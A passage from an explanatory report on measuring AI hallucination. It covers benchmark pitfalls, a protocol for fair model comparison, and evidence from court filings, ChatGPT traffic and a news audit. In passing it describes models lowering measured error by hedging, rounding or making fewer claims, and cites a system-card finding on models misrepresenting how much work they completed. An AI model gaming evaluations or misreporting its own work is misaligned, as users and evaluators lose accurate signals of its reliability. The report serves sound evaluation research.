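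Counting claims can reward a model for making only its safest ones. KGHaluBench avoids this by requiring three specific facts and counting a missing fact as an error. However, this means its fact-level "hallucination" rate mixes falsehoods with omissions, which do different kinds of harm.

Vague answers, like short ones, can lower a model's measured hallucination rate. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heat content of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 28.0 is graded incorrect, but 25 is graded partly correct. Partly correct answers don't count as hallucinations or reduce the net score, so a model could benefit from rounding its figures whenever it was unsure. Rounding is often honest, but a test that requires precision should report the number of partly correct answers separately from abstentions.

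### Leaked questions and easier tasks

A model that has seen the test questions in training can correctly answer ones it otherwise couldn't, as Grok 4 Heavy may have done with the olympiad proofs described earlier. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on its public and private AA-Omniscience questions. Across 86 models, the two sets of net scores correlated at 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

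That is good evidence that publishing the questions hasn't inflated scores in general. An average over 86 models could still hide one model with a large advantage, so the gap for each model is more useful than the mean. The comparison also can't detect a leak of the private questions, which would raise scores on both sets.

Altering old questions is another way to avoid the problem of leaks, but it can make the questions harder. Zhou and colleagues automatically added distractions and misleading context to their image questions, and models hallucinated more on the altered versions. The average question also became about 17 times as long. The results show that the models are easy to confuse, but not how much of their original performance came from memorisation.

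The mix of questions affects the hallucination rate just as much. Valjakka and colleagues drew their questions from three collections. Human annotators labelled 72.3 per cent of answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, as hallucinated, but only about 30 per cent of answers to each of the other two. The overall rate was 44.6 per cent. Dropping HotpotQA would have cut it to 30.5 per cent without any change in the models or their answers. In the image test, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 14 per cent of questions about whether an object was present and on 98 per cent of questions it should have declined to answer, so its overall rate depends mostly on how many of each type the test includes.

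### A protocol for a fair comparison

A developer or an outside tester who wanted to know whether a new model really hallucinates less than an old one could proceed as follows:

1. Write fresh questions after both models have finished training, keep them private, and fix the mix of subjects and difficulty in advance. Include questions that a model should answer and questions that it should decline.
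2. Give both models the same instructions, tools and computing budget. If users will have a search engine, test with and without one.
3. Compare the models' whole error-coverage curves, or at least their error rates at several equal levels of coverage. Where a model reports no usable confidence, agreement between repeated answers can stand in for it.
4. Count the true, false and uncheckable claims in every answer, and report answers that are correct but vague as a separate category. Run part of the test with a fixed answer length.
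5. Use one version of one marker, with one definition of hallucination, for both models. Then have people check a random sample of its verdicts without knowing which model wrote the answer or what the marker decided. The sample should include passed and flagged answers, short and long.
6. Measure what users may have lost, such as correct answers, relevant details and replies to questions that the model could have answered.
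7. Report confidence intervals. Claims within one answer tend to be wrong together, so the calculation should treat each question, not each claim, as the independent unit.

The human check has to estimate the marker's errors separately for each model, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a difference between them. Suppose 20 per cent of the answers from both models contain a hallucination, and the marker catches 80 per cent of these. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the old model's answers without hallucinations, which are long, but only 2 per cent of the new model's, which are short. The reported rate would fall from 24 to 17.6 per cent, a reduction of more than a quarter, although both models hallucinate equally often.

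The test may also need to be large. A tester would need about 3,200 questions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 10 to 8 per cent, if the two models answered different questions. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number. Running the same test ten times doesn't replace a larger one, because repetition shows how much a model's answers vary but not whether other questions would have given a different result.

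Each kind of false reduction should leave its own pattern in the results:

| Cause of the lower rate | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More abstention | Coverage falls, and the two models make equally many errors at equal coverage |
| Fewer claims | True and false claims per answer fall together, and the false share stays the same |
| Vaguer claims | Partly correct answers replace wrong ones, and the gap closes when the question demands an exact figure |
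| More lenient marker | The gap closes when people, or the old marker, grade both models' answers |
| Marker that favours short answers | The gap closes when both models write answers of the same length |
| Leaked questions | The rate falls on published questions but not on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Easier mix of questions | The overall rate falls, but the rate within each subject and difficulty level does not |
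| Better tools | The gap closes when both models have the same search engine, or none |

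## Errors and users' trust observed in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people ask what they want to know, decide for themselves whether to check the answer, and face the consequences. In benchmarks, by contrast, designers choose the questions, and in experiments, researchers tell participants what to judge. Courts, developers and journalists have all collected evidence from ordinary use, but nobody assigns people at random to use AI or do without it, and most errors leave no public record.

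### Court filings with invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a New York judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

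The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the researcher Damien Charlotin started in 2025. He includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed. The database doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries concern people representing themselves.

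Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) puts the number of cases in the database at about 712 at the end of 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

Each of these filings is a false acceptance with real consequences, because someone relied on an invented source. But a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the database, because it doesn't count the invented citations, possibly many, that people noticed and removed before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in AI legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

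A fake citation that reaches a court enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) describes a search of Westlaw, a legal database. Only one of the 11 opinions came from a state trial court. Those courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely appear on Westlaw.

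Some errors are also easier to notice than others. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can reveal that a case doesn't exist or that its name and reference don't match. Finding a wrong page reference, an altered quotation or a misrepresented ruling requires checking the opinion itself. Misrepresenting a real case gives an argument a false premise, just as inventing a case does, but it is more likely to go unnoticed.

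*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. A second list would help researchers estimate how many cases both lists miss. Suppose one list has 1,000 filings, another has 800, and 400 appear on both. The first list contains half of the second, so it might contain half of all such filings, which would put the total at about 2,000. This estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent. In practice, both would probably include the most conspicuous cases, so the true total would be higher than the estimate.

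### Rising counts and falling error rates

A count like Charlotin's depends on how many people use AI, how often it makes mistakes that they fail to catch, and how often courts record those mistakes. An invented example shows how these can move in different directions:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% | 1% |
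| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of these that courts record | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Cases counted | 200 | 800 | 600 |

In year 2 the count quadruples even though the error rate halves, because use quadruples and courts record twice the share of errors. In year 3 the count falls by a quarter even though 1,000 more filings contain invented citations. The count could fall this way if, for example, judges stopped writing about a familiar problem or lawyers withdrew faulty filings before a judge ruled on them.

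AI use has grown in parts of the legal profession. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Liu and colleagues present the yearly growth in fabricated citations as contrary to predictions that newer models would hallucinate less. But more use or better detection could also raise the count, so without figures for both, the growth is compatible with those predictions.

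The latest figures, however, show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but late entries could also explain much of the decline. The four figures total 1,390, so if they go by the date of each decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database had only about 712 cases when 2025 ended, so some 230 older ones were added later, raising the total for those years by about a third. The same increase would bring the third quarter's figure to about 500. The first quarter's figure may grow too, though probably by less, since Charlotin has had longer to find those cases.

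### Invented citations among ordinary mistakes

Researchers can check citations directly instead of relying on judges. In *A Typology of Typos*, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this for a dataset of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI became common. About 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT.

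Those earlier years are the closest this evidence comes to a control group. They show that a bad citation isn't proof of AI use, since human authors also get names and numbers wrong. These human errors also make a small effect of AI hard to detect. Among a million citations, about 60,000 would be defective anyway, and another 1,000 invented by AI would raise the rate only from 6.0 to 6.1 per cent. The result rules out a large increase in bad citations, but not a few thousand serious ones.

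Sobel, Liu and Park separate two requirements that a defect rate combines. A citation must lead the reader to a real authority, and the author must describe that authority defensibly. A citation with the wrong page number may still meet both requirements, because a reader can find the case by its name. A citation to a case that doesn't exist fails the first requirement, but a program that checks millions of references may put both errors in the same category.

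### Factual errors in ChatGPT conversations

Developers can see far more of ordinary use than courts can. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published error rates for four models on real users' ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Responses with a major error | Claims that were wrong | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
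|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.0% | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. It made about 70 per cent fewer wrong claims per response than o3 but only about 6 per cent fewer correct ones, so making fewer claims can't explain most of the improvement. The evidence for this is weaker for gpt-5-main, which made 38 per cent fewer wrong claims and 13 per cent fewer correct ones than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

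The smaller models in the same family show a very different pattern on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 per cent of the questions, compared with 75 per cent for its predecessor, o4-mini. But the newer model also got slightly fewer right (22 per cent compared with 24) and abstained on 52 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. Its lower error rate could therefore reflect only greater caution, but the traffic figures suggest that the larger model also gave better answers, at least when it could search the web.

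A model can also look much worse on a benchmark than it does in use. The GPT-5 that Robertson and colleagues tested on KGHaluBench supplied only about 63 per cent of the requested facts correctly. It was probably the thinking model, because OpenAI offers that model directly to outside developers. On ChatGPT traffic, only 4.5 per cent of the thinking model's claims were wrong. Both figures can be right because ChatGPT's users choose their own subjects and the traffic measure ignores facts that the model leaves out.

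Comparisons between OpenAI's own reports need the same care. Aigazine, an AI news site, summarises a later test for GPT-5.2, in which an automatic marker with web access checked answers to thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The site reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1 per cent of claims and 7.3 per cent of responses. The earlier figures for what appears to be the same model were 4.5 per cent of claims and 4.8 per cent of responses. The rate for claims fell by three-quarters while the rate for responses rose by half, so the prompts, the marking or the product must have changed between the two tests. A lower error rate in a later report is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the developer retests the older model in the same way.

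OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test for some kinds of misbehaviour that used a uniform random sample of text conversations from users who let the company use their data. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each wrote a new final reply to the same conversations, and an automatic marker labelled the replies. Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5.

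To test the method, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's new replies with its original ones. The rates of misbehaviour typically differed by a factor of 1.5, even though the same model wrote both. Comparing two sets of new replies removes some of that error but not necessarily all of it. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it can't show whether users would have believed the new reply or what they would have asked next.

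### Errors that users report

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations that people flagged as containing factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

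Suppose the older model makes 10 claims per response and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. About 65 per cent of its responses will contain at least one error. If the share of wrong claims falls by 23 per cent, to 7.7 per cent, but the number of claims rises to about 12.5, around 63 per cent of responses will still contain an error. The lower error rate helps someone who relies on one fact in a response, but someone who needs the whole response to be right will hardly notice a difference.

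OpenAI says these conversations are not representative, because it chose them to capture cases especially prone to hallucination. They are also skewed toward errors that users notice, since users can flag only those. If a model's mistakes became more convincing, users would flag fewer of them, and the next test set would omit the ones they missed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also measured whether a model repeated the error that the user had flagged. Sol did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall, so fixing reported mistakes can leave most of the others in place.

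### Journalists' audit of news answers

Outsiders can test live products without access to users' conversations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assessment covered 14 languages, and journalists from the broadcasters took part.

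beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content 45% of the Time* reports that four assistants misrepresented news content in 45 per cent of answers. This figure includes poor sourcing, so a true statement with the wrong source could count against an assistant. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the average for the other three was about 35 per cent.

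The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025, and the comparison showed some improvement. It is hard to know how much of this came from better models, because the second round added countries, languages and journalists, any of which could change the result. Correct answers also change with the news. If a country changes prime minister between rounds, an assistant that relies on old training data will now get "Who is the prime minister?" wrong, even if it answered correctly before.

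A change in how often an assistant refuses questions can hide an improvement in its answers. Suppose an assistant refuses 10 of 100 questions in the first round and gives faulty answers to 45 of the other 90, an error rate of 50 per cent. In the second round it answers all 100, with faulty answers to 40 of the original 90 and 8 of the 10 it had refused. Its overall error rate falls only to 48 per cent, although the rate on the questions it answered both times falls to 44 per cent. Users also receive 48 faulty answers instead of 45. An auditor should therefore report refusals, results on questions answered in both rounds and results on newly answered questions separately.

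Companies can also update a product during an audit, so answers collected a few weeks apart may come from different models. The results are now more than a year old, and the products have changed a great deal since then. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help show when each change occurred.

### Stated trust and checking

None of this evidence shows directly how far users believed what they read. Researchers can survey large numbers of people about whether they trust AI answers and how often they check them, but a general attitude doesn't reliably predict which claims someone will accept. Like the student in the first section who called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway, people who represent themselves in court may rely on a chatbot they don't trust. Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get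 a lawyer.

People's reports that they checked an AI's answer are also hard to interpret. In *Mata*, the lawyers got their copies of the decisions from ChatGPT, which had made the original mistake. Someone who asked it for copies in good faith could truthfully say in a survey that they had looked up the cases. It would be useful to ask respondents what they consulted and whether it was independent of the AI.

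People who check most of the answers they receive may still miss many of the wrong ones. Suppose people receive 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and check 600 against a reliable source. If they choose which answers to check at random, they will check about 30 of the wrong ones and accept the other 20. But if they mostly check answers that look doubtful, and the wrong ones are convincing, they might check only 10 of the wrong ones and accept the other 40. In both cases they would report in a survey that they check 60 per cent of answers. To distinguish the cases, researchers would have to record which answers people accepted and then determine which of those were wrong.
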